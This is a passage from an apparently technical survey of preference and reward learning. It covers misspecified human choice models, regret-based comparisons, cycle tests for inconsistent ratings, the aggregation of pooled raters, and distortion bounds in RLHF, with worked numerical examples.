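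For two specific biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself. If a person discounts the future by γ* and the analyst assumes γ, it is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)).

With four actions, rewards up to 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the formula gives 40. That is too large to be informative, since even a model that gives a probability of 0.1% to something the person always does has a divergence of only 6.9. The formula shows that the error vanishes as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but experiments are a better guide to the error's usual size.

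The experiments were more encouraging. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth θ or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too impatient. The analyst assumed they had neither bias. The error in the inferred θ grew steadily with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, when simulated players misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game.

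Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The task was to infer the pad's position, and the estimate kept improving as Hong and colleagues shifted the assumed model of the player step by step from a near-optimal one to the imitation policy.

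This is good evidence that improving a choice model can bring gradual benefits. However, the analyst had to infer only one number, and every intermediate model was a mixture that included the right answer. A researcher with a mistaken theory of human behaviour may improve its predictions without describing people's mistakes more accurately.

### Mistakes that help and mistakes that mislead

Random mistakes can reveal the sizes of utility gaps. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find that systematic mistakes can also be informative if the analyst knows about them. They model each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. For example, impatience changes the discounting, and overconfidence changes the probabilities of what happens next.

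In one test, an observer watched a simulated driver merge into traffic and had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. The functions differed in how much weight they gave to speed, among other things. The observer knew how many steps ahead each driver planned. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four functions. Drivers that planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed.

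| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of recovered and true reward (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

A random guess among four candidates is right 25% of the time, so watching the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing. The probabilities in the table come from a Bayesian method, and the similarities come from a separate algorithm that returns a single estimate.

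Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 small random environments. Every type of bias they tried, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, had some strength at which a biased person's choices revealed more about their preferences than a fully rational person's did. Many other strengths made inference harder, so the result doesn't show that biased people's preferences are usually easier to infer.

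An analyst who assumed standard noisy rationality did far worse than one who assumed the true bias, and often worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An analyst using the standard model assumes they considered both, and so infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

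An imprecise model of the bias was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. This was true when the analyst knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength, and when the analyst mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But each simulated person had exactly one bias, and real people are harder to model because they have several at once, some of which researchers have probably not discovered.

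### Options the person never considered

The choice model also needs a list of the options the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye and they did not notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

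More data can make this worse. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the cheap packet is worth 1 more to the shopper and that the flashy one is. If the shopper noticed only the flashy packet, buying it is no evidence either way. But if the robot uses the Bradley-Terry model and assumes the shopper chose between both packets, one purchase raises the probability that the shopper values the flashy packet more to 73%, and five purchases raise it to 99%.

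Freedman and colleagues tested different kinds of mismatch in four gridworlds with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred the reward while assuming that a different set of routes was available. The table gives the average regret over 24 cases of each kind of mismatch, compared with a robot that knew the true set. A negative number means the wrong assumption helped.

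| Was the best route open to the person? | Assumed set compared with the true set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot's errors were usually too small to change its route. The averages in the first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the true set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret when the person would demonstrate the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

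The last row is bad because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases the person had only poor routes available and chose the best one, but the robot's list included none of the worse routes. The chosen route was therefore the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a generous set of options, which makes the case in the last row less likely. The peanut example shows the drawback of this advice, since the robot's set was too large and the best packet was not available to the shopper. On these figures, it is reasonable to accept an average regret of 0.23 to avoid one of 2.06. But the sets in the experiment were random, and real people overlook options for particular reasons.

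### Judging decisions instead of rewards

When people compare two clips of behaviour, the standard model assumes that they add up the reward in each clip. They may instead judge how good the decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare regret, meaning here how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

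V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state onwards. The regret model puts the difference in regret, instead of the difference in summed reward, into the logistic function.

Suppose Ana compares two one-minute clips of her tea robot. In the first it sets off through the garden, and in the second it stands still. Each clip has a reward of −1 for the minute of waiting, so the standard model predicts that she prefers each clip half the time. But the clips end in different positions. The best plan is worth 5 at the start of both clips, 6 at the end of the first, and 5 at the end of the second. Setting off therefore has a regret of 5 − (−1 + 6) = 0, while standing still has a regret of 5 − (−1 + 5) = 1. The regret model predicts that Ana prefers the first clip 73% of the time, and it seems unlikely that a real person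 would be indifferent.

The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high reward but is usually a bad decision. The regret model subtracts the effect of luck and compares only the decisions. For example, suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble gives either +11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice, but it would be a mistake if the win were only +9. In both cases, someone who judges by reward without noise ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe action in the second. Their comparisons therefore identify the best policy even without noise.

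*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports an experiment to find out which model fits people better. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Reaching the destination was worth +50 and hitting a sheep −50, and either one ended the trip. Each move was worth −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, and some squares had a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. The experimenters set these rewards, so they could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every clip. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better policies.

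This evidence against the standard model comes from real people, but only from a single game in which every action had a predictable result. It therefore doesn't test whether people still favour a good decision when bad luck leads to a poor result. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand well.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why training with the standard model works as well as it does, even if people judge by regret. In that case, fitting the standard model to their preferences gives each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. In Ana's case, the advantage is 0 for setting off and −1 for standing still. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative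 one, so a robot that treats these numbers as rewards still prefers the best actions. The advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping, with V as the potential.

Errors in the estimated advantages can be harmful when a robot can return to a state it has already visited. If the estimates along a loop add up to slightly more than zero, a robot that treats them as rewards gains by going round the loop forever instead of delivering the tea. Knox and colleagues conclude that treating advantages as rewards does little damage if the developer deals with this problem. A simpler approach is to skip the planning and take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. Both approaches need care in a new environment, because the estimated advantages depend on where actions led in the old one.

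### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for exact conditions under which a wrong choice model still gives a good enough reward function. Let g be the true rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and f the rule the analyst assumes. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward function R̂ for which f(R̂) equals the observed behaviour g(R), where R is the true reward function. The model f is robust to the error if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate define equivalence in two ways, as having the same best policies or as ranking all policies in the same order.

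| Assumed model | Real behaviour that still gives the right best policies | Real behaviour that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None that differs from the model | None |
| Noisy, with better actions more likely | Any in which the best actions are the most frequent in every state, and every action sometimes happens | The same model with a different amount of noise |
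| Maximum entropy | No simple description | The same model with a different amount of noise |

The most reassuring result, in the middle row, is that the analyst will still find the best policy under almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as Ana takes the best action more often than any other. Short-sightedness can break this condition by making a worse action the most frequent one in some states. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational was very harmful. If we also need to know which of two imperfect policies is better, a wrong noise level is almost the only harmless error.

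None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate later showed that this holds even for arbitrarily small errors. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a reward function and its opposite are 1 apart. With any error in the discount factor, however small, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

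Potential shaping causes this. Suppose an analyst assumes that Ana discounts by 0.89, when the true factor is 0.9. Shaping calculated with 0.89 doesn't affect the analyst's fit, so the recovered reward could include a potential of 1,000 for the park. When a robot plans with the correct factor of 0.9, the added amounts no longer cancel. They lower the value of going to the park and staying there by 100, far more than the 8 it is worth to Ana, so the robot would keep her at home. With a potential of 10, the loss would be only 1, and the robot would still take her to the park. The worst case therefore depends on allowing rewards hundreds of times larger than any of Ana's.

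Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can be enough to reverse the recovered reward. The proof relies on people with extremely weak preferences. Such people act almost at random, as do people with opposite and equally weak preferences, so a slight change in behaviour makes one group look like the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people are unlikely and suggest setting a minimum size for rewards.

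Skalse and Abate also object to the more optimistic analysis by Hong and colleagues. It measures error by the distance between reward parameters, but two reward functions can be close in that sense and still lead to very different policies. It also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Both objections are fair, but the two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues rule out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit, and Skalse and Abate allow reward functions that most analysts would never consider.

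The task determines which analysis is the better guide. Hong and colleagues' experiments are closer to the case of an analyst who estimates a few weights, within known limits, from behaviour in a familiar setting. That analyst can expect a better choice model to give a better reward function. If the reward function is instead a neural network that can assign any reward to any situation, Skalse and Abate's analysis is closer, and a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that the reward is right.

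In either case, the analyst needs to check the choice model, and can't do so from a record of behaviour without also knowing something about what the person wants. Hong and colleagues could measure their error because they knew where the landing pad was, and the delivery experiment could compare two models of judgment because its designers had set the rewards. Tasks like these, where someone else chooses the goal, are probably the best place to learn what mistakes people make, but people may not make the same mistakes when the goals are their own.

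## Data that no single utility function fits

Some sets of win rates can't come from any utility function, even after allowing for random mistakes. This can happen because one person's choices are inconsistent, or because a dataset pools people who are each consistent but want different things. The fitting procedure still returns utilities for such data, so detecting the problem takes a separate test.

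### The cycle test

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal u(A) − u(B). The log-odds around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, sum to zero because each utility is added once and subtracted once. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some utility function fits them. To construct one, we can set C's utility to 0 and every other item's utility to the sum of the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to C. All chains from an item to C give the same sum, because two chains with different sums would form a loop with a nonzero total.

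The test extends the rule about odds from three items to loops of any length. Ana's record of 85, 85 and 76 wins, which breaks that rule, gives a total of 1.73 + 1.73 − 1.15 = 2.32. With 100 comparisons per pair, that total is about five standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

It is enough to check a set of independent loops, because all other loops are combinations of these. In a connected record, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of items plus one, so three items compared in all three pairs give one loop. HH-RLHF consists of isolated pairs and has no loops, so the test can't detect any inconsistency in its raters' judgments, however large. Most reward model datasets have this problem.

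### Splitting a record into a utility and a loop

A record that fails the test may still be mostly consistent. The Hodge decomposition measures how consistent it is by splitting the log-odds into a part that comes from a utility function and a cyclic part that no utility function can represent. The utility part is a least-squares fit to the log-odds that weights each pair by how often it occurs, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

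When all pairs are equally common, each item's utility is its average log-odds against all the items, counting itself as zero. In the record of 85, 85 and 76 wins, this gives 0.96 for A, 0 for B and −0.96 for C. Subtracting the utility gaps from the log-odds leaves an even loop of 0.77 for A over B, B over C and C over A. The squared utility gaps and squared remainders add up to the sum of the squared log-odds, and the cyclic part accounts for 24% of that total.

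With C at zero, the utilities are 1.92, 0.96 and 0, close to the 2, 1 and 0 that Bradley-Terry gave for the same record. Bradley-Terry minimises Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of squared error, but Xing proves that the two sets of utilities converge as the log-odds get smaller.

Another way to handle an inconsistent record is to look for the ordering that contradicts the fewest comparisons, as Alice did when Bob made mistakes. This ranks the items but doesn't measure the differences in utility between them. It can also force an arbitrary choice. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, three orderings tie for the fewest contradictions, and each puts a different item first. The Hodge decomposition instead gives all three items the same utility and classifies the whole record as cyclic. The search for an ordering is also hard, since ten items already have 3.6 million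 orderings and no known method is fast for every large record, whereas the Hodge decomposition only requires solving linear equations. But the two methods can disagree about which item is best, and the ordering is sometimes right.

### Hard because close and hard because hidden

Xing offers an explanation of how loops arise even when a rater has consistent values. It starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how closely to examine their options by weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort. The theory motivates a simple formula for each pair:

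log-odds = default + attention × (true utility gap).

The true utility here is the value the rater would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero if the rater notices none of the difference, and grows as the difference becomes easier to see. The default covers habits unrelated to the difference, such as favouring the response on the left or the one with better formatting.

Suppose raters prefer one response 52.5% of the time, or log-odds of 0.1. The comparison may be hard because the responses are close in value, with a gap of 0.1 and attention at 1. It may instead be hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a serious but subtle error, with a gap of 2 and attention at 0.05. Bradley-Terry returns a gap of 0.1 in both cases.

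Low attention also makes labels less informative. To decide which response is better with at most a 5% chance of error, when there is no default, we need at least

3.24 / (attention × gap)²

labels. That is 324 in both cases above. If more time or better tools raised attention to the hidden error from 0.05 to 0.5, the minimum would fall to 4. This complicates the advice to ask about the pair whose winner is hardest to predict. A hidden pair stays near 50% however often we ask about it, so the rule would keep choosing it and learn very little.

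The labels determine only the log-odds, so they can't separate the three quantities in the formula. Any utilities and any levels of attention fit the labels perfectly if each pair's default makes up the rest of the log-odds, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could match any reward function to any behaviour by choosing a suitable planner. If we assume that all defaults are zero, we can read the order from the majority in each pair. The gaps remain undetermined, because doubling a gap and halving the attention leaves the log-odds unchanged.

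Some defaults pass the cycle test. Suppose a careful answer is worth 1 more than a confident one, attention multiplies this difference by 0.5, as it does for every pair, and raters' liking for a confident style adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the confident answer. The careful answer then has log-odds of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and loses 62% of the time. If every response has a fixed bonus for style, the bonuses cancel around any loop, just as utilities do. A record that passes the test therefore fits some utility function, but that function may reflect style as much as value.

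### A fit that reverses the top two

When attention differs between pairs, the fit can rank items wrongly even though every majority is right. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. For a small number ε, attention is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. This could happen if B and C were two drafts of the same essay, so that a reader sees at once what C leaves out, while A was a different essay that takes careful reading to compare with either. The log-odds are then

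A over B: ε, A over C: ε, B over C: 5ε.

Averaging each item's log-odds gives (0 + ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3 for A, (−ε + 0 + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3 for B and (−ε − 5ε + 0)/3 = −2ε for C. Adding 2ε to each puts C at zero, A at 8ε/3 and B at 10ε/3. B ranks first because its log-odds against C are 5ε, compared with ε for A, even though A is better than B and most people who compare them say so.

The result also holds when ε is not tiny. With ε = 0.4, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A full Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, with scores of 1.10 and 0.99. With 100 comparisons per pair, the true order contradicts 40 + 40 + 12 = 92 of them, and the order with B on top contradicts 112, so choosing the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons would have given the correct ranking here.

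### Evidence of inattention and loops

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in an existing experiment in which 25 people judged, over 31,854 trials, which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true gap, meaning how much closer one bar was than the other, was known. The sharpness of their choices varied sixfold from person to person. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Responses took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

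This further supports recording response times as a measure of preference strength, but it is weaker support for using them to find hidden differences. Both bars were in plain view, so people were mostly slow when the comparison was close. Someone who completely misses an error in a long text may answer quickly.

Xing looked for loops in real preferences using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Treating the models as items makes loops possible. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which gives 43 independent loops. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Some of that is chance, since the cyclic part averaged 2.5% in votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, but only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

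No single score per model fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for chance. The theory predicted a loss of 0.0038 bits from the cyclic part alone. The evidence is somewhat weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, with a 6% probability of arising by chance.

Whether inattention causes the loops is much less certain. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and Xing notes that this fits the theory because code is hard to judge. But maths prompts showed no excess, though errors in maths are also easy to miss, and the coding result could be due to chance. Xing also acknowledges that the votes combine many people and prompts, which can produce loops without any inattention. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and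 the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

### Pooled people and the Borda count

Suppose 100 people on Ana's street have to choose an event for a street party. Each has a firm ranking and makes no mistakes.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Concert | Dinner | Film |
| 12 | Concert | Film | Dinner |
| 40 | Dinner | Film | Concert |

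The concert beats both the dinner and the film 60 to 40, and the dinner beats the film 88 to 12. These are the same win rates as the inattentive rater's with ε = 0.4, so the fitted utilities are again 1.10 for the dinner, 0.99 for the concert and 0 for the film. We can't tell from these win rates whether raters overlooked something or wanted different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the answers but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater was. It proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to data pooled across hidden contexts ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the other options.

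The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Raising an option's utility raises its predicted wins, so if all options face each other equally often, the one with more wins must have the higher utility. The dinner has 40 + 88 = 128 wins, the concert 120 and the film 52, so the fit ranks them in that order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality of predicted and actual wins to Zermelo, who assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had produced the results, but the ranking by wins holds even when no such model did.

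Whether the dinner is the right choice depends on how much people value their second choice. Suppose that everyone's favourite event is worth 1 to them, their least favourite 0, and their second choice some number m in between. The concert then averages 0.60 and the dinner 0.40 + 0.48m. With m = 0.5, the dinner averages 0.64 and is the better choice. With m = 0.2, it averages about 0.50 and the concert is better. The answers to every comparison are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can choose correctly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for comparison data in general.

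The standard fit can rank options in the wrong order even when the majority in every pair prefers the one with the higher average utility. This happens when m = 0.2, where the fit ranks the dinner above the concert. The fit gives the right order if differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every option, which is roughly what Thurstone assumed about a single person.

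The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of options they rank below it, so it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for university applicants, used mostly by people from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information lower scores. The loss to the few who need it could far outweigh the small convenience to everyone else. But ignoring strong feelings can also protect other people when a small group has extreme demands.

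Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. They also describe two ways in which the result depends on details that have little to do with anyone's values:

- **Majority labels.** Many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many other options each one beats by majority. On Ana's street, the concert wins.
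- **Near-duplicates.** If the list included a second, almost identical dinner that split the vote evenly with the first, the concert would have 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 wins and each dinner 40 + 50 + 88 = 178. The concert would win, though nobody had changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this is a realistic worry.

Raters can also gain by lying. If nine of the 48 people in the first row claimed to prefer the film to the dinner, the dinner would drop to 119 wins and their favourite, the concert, would come first.

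Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgments preferred the harmful response on 25% of jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of their method cut this to 13% by scoring each response near the bottom of its distribution, so that a response lost points if some raters might strongly object. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The approach is useful for flagging disagreement, but the spreads it estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distributions.

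### The sign estimator

If the aim is average utility, the standard fit gives too little weight to people with clear preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive this for utilities that are weighted sums of features, when the differences between the two options' features are Gaussian. The fitted feature weights are then proportional to an average of people's own feature weights. Each person counts in that average in proportion to the mean of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their probability of choosing a given option. For a single pair, p(1 − p) is 0.24 for someone who chooses one option 60% of the time and about 0.01 for someone who chooses it 99% of the time.

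Aouad and colleagues' remedy changes only the loss function. The sign estimator looks for the utility function that ranks the chosen option higher in as many comparisons as possible. This is again the ordering with the fewest contradictions, extended to options nobody has compared. Ordinary training can't optimise a count of right and wrong answers, because small changes to the utilities usually leave the count unchanged. They therefore replace the count with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training.

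The method recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every group that departs from it in one direction, an equally large group departs just as far in the other. When two options have the same average utility, symmetry makes the choices split evenly. Raising one option's average pushes its win rate above 50%, so the majority always favours the option with the higher average. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. The method finds the relative sizes of the weights but not their overall scale.

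Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. A language model played each one, guided by a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and judged pairs of chatbot answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit disagreed with the average utility on about 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8%. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated and true weights from 63° to 41°. The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the method can work when its main assumption doesn't hold exactly, but real raters may not differ from each other in the way these did.

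The sign estimator fails when preferences are strongly asymmetric. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option, by 1 unit of utility, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the strong preference is 3 units, the first option is worse by 0.2 on average but still wins 53% of comparisons, so both the standard fit and the sign estimator choose it. On Ana's street, the sign estimator would choose the concert, which is right if m = 0.2 and wrong if m = 0.5.

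A more direct solution is to record who gave each answer. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a single policy for everyone works best when it optimizes the average reward across types of user, and that learning this average requires information about the raters. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), they also found that the pooled fit differs from an average of individual choice probabilities by a term that reflects how much preferences vary.

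### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, with the utility gap between two options multiplied by a number β. With β = 5, someone whose utilities for the two options differ by 1 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest and with unlimited data.

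If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons reveal nothing. With β = 5, suppose that about 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can identify the special answer, although its average utility of 0.025 is two and a half times that of the others.

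The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as utility gaps grow. A utility gap of 1 moves one person's choice probability 49 percentage points away from 50%. A hundred people with gaps of 0.01 have the same total utility at stake, but their shifts add up to 125 points, so the data undercount strong preferences by a factor of about 2.5. However, the absolute loss in the example is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

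The standard fit can do worse than this limit. If the system is free to choose any answer, the distortion is at most the square of that limit, or 6.4 for β = 5, and for large β it can be at least about β. But developers normally keep the trained model close to the reference policy, the model they started with. Gölz and colleagues show that under this constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

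Their construction has three answers, with β = 10. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve c, which wins nearly every time. Because of the minority, b beats c in 0.025% of comparisons and a beats c in 0.022%, so the reward model scores b slightly above a. This would be harmless if the system could answer c, but the reference policy almost never produces c, and staying close to it leaves a choice between a and b. Training therefore favors b, whose average utility is 0.0002, over a, whose average utility is 0.1, about 500 times as much.

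*Distortion of AI Alignment* also shows that Nash learning, a method that doesn't fit a utility function, avoids this problem. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of direct comparisons, averaged over people. Even the policy with the highest average utility doesn't beat such a policy more than half the time, which is enough to reach the best possible distortion, however the developer chose the pairs.

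These limits all apply to systems that treat everyone alike. If half the users value only one answer and the other half value only another, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a system that knows each user's group can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups of users. On people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

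In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defended the standard method in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference policy produces. They measure this mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability among the compared answers and its probability under the reference policy. In a representative range of closeness to the reference policy, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β · B. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to β, the best possible rate, though the constant may be larger.

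The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions:

- **Where the comparisons come from.** Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch. In the example with β = 10, c has to appear more than 20,000 times as often as a or b in the comparisons, yet almost never in the reference policy's answers. They left the matched case open. Oko and colleagues settle it and put a limit on the mismatch in the other cases.
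- **What happens to the scores.** Gölz and colleagues use the fitted scores as they are. Oko and colleagues analyse a version with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before training.

Which result applies depends on where a developer gets the answers that people compare. A developer who uses fresh answers from the model in training is close to the matched case, but one who reuses comparisons of another model's answers may not be. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A loss described this way can still be proportional to β, so a population whose members choose very consistently could lose most of the average utility available to it.

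Both analyses also assume that everyone has the same β, although sharpness varied by a factor of six even in the task with tilted bars. People with a lower β split their choices more evenly between two options at the same utility gap, so their preferences would have less influence on the win rates. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 is also a decision about how much each person's preferences should count, and no number of comparisons can show whether that decision is right.

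## Measuring recovery by correlation, error and prediction accuracy

Researchers check recovered utilities against the true utilities in simulations, and against held-out choices in studies of real people. Both checks have several standard measures, and a utility function can score perfectly on one of them and still lead to bad decisions.

Suppose Ana can win a mug, a book, a restaurant voucher or a holiday in a raffle, and her true utilities for these prizes are 0, 1, 2 and 10. A fitting procedure returns 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the order and three of the four numbers are right. The organisers then let her choose between the voucher and a coin flip that wins her either the holiday or the mug. The flip's true expected utility is 5, compared with 2 for the voucher, but under the recovered function it is only 1.5. A machine that used this function to choose for Ana would take the voucher, with a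 regret of 3 units of expected utility.

### Comparing two lists of utilities

Let u(i) be the true utility of outcome i and v(i) the recovered one, with averages ū and v̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (u(i) − ū)(v(i) − v̄) / √(Σ (u(i) − ū)² · Σ (v(i) − v̄)²).

The correlation r lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 only if v is a positive multiple of u plus a constant. This suits von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. For the raffle, r is 15.5/17.7, or about 0.88.

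The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. If there are no ties and d(i) is the difference between an outcome's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6 · Σ d(i)² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of outcomes. The Kendall correlation counts pairs of outcomes. With C pairs in the same order under both functions and D pairs in opposite orders, it is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Both are 1 for the raffle because both depend only on order. They would still be 1 if the holiday were worth 10,000 to Ana, but the regret from taking the voucher would then be 4,998.

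Squared error takes the sizes of the gaps into account, but it needs a common scale. The usual remedy is to choose the multiplier a > 0 and the constant b that make

(1/n) · Σ (u(i) − a·v(i) − b)²

as small as possible. Here a = 3.1 and b = −1.4, which turns the recovered utilities into −1.4, 1.7, 4.8 and 7.9. The mean squared error is 3.7, and its square root is 1.9. Rescaling doesn't repair the decision, since the flip is now worth 3.25 and the voucher 4.8. When r is positive, the matched error also equals the variance of the true utilities times 1 − r², so it repeats the Pearson correlation in units of utility.

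Pearson correlation can also mislead in the other direction. If the recovered utilities are instead 2, 1, 0 and 10, the first three prizes are in reverse order.

| Recovered utilities | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Root mean squared error, matched | Regret: voucher or coin flip | Regret: mug, book or voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0, 10 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 2 |

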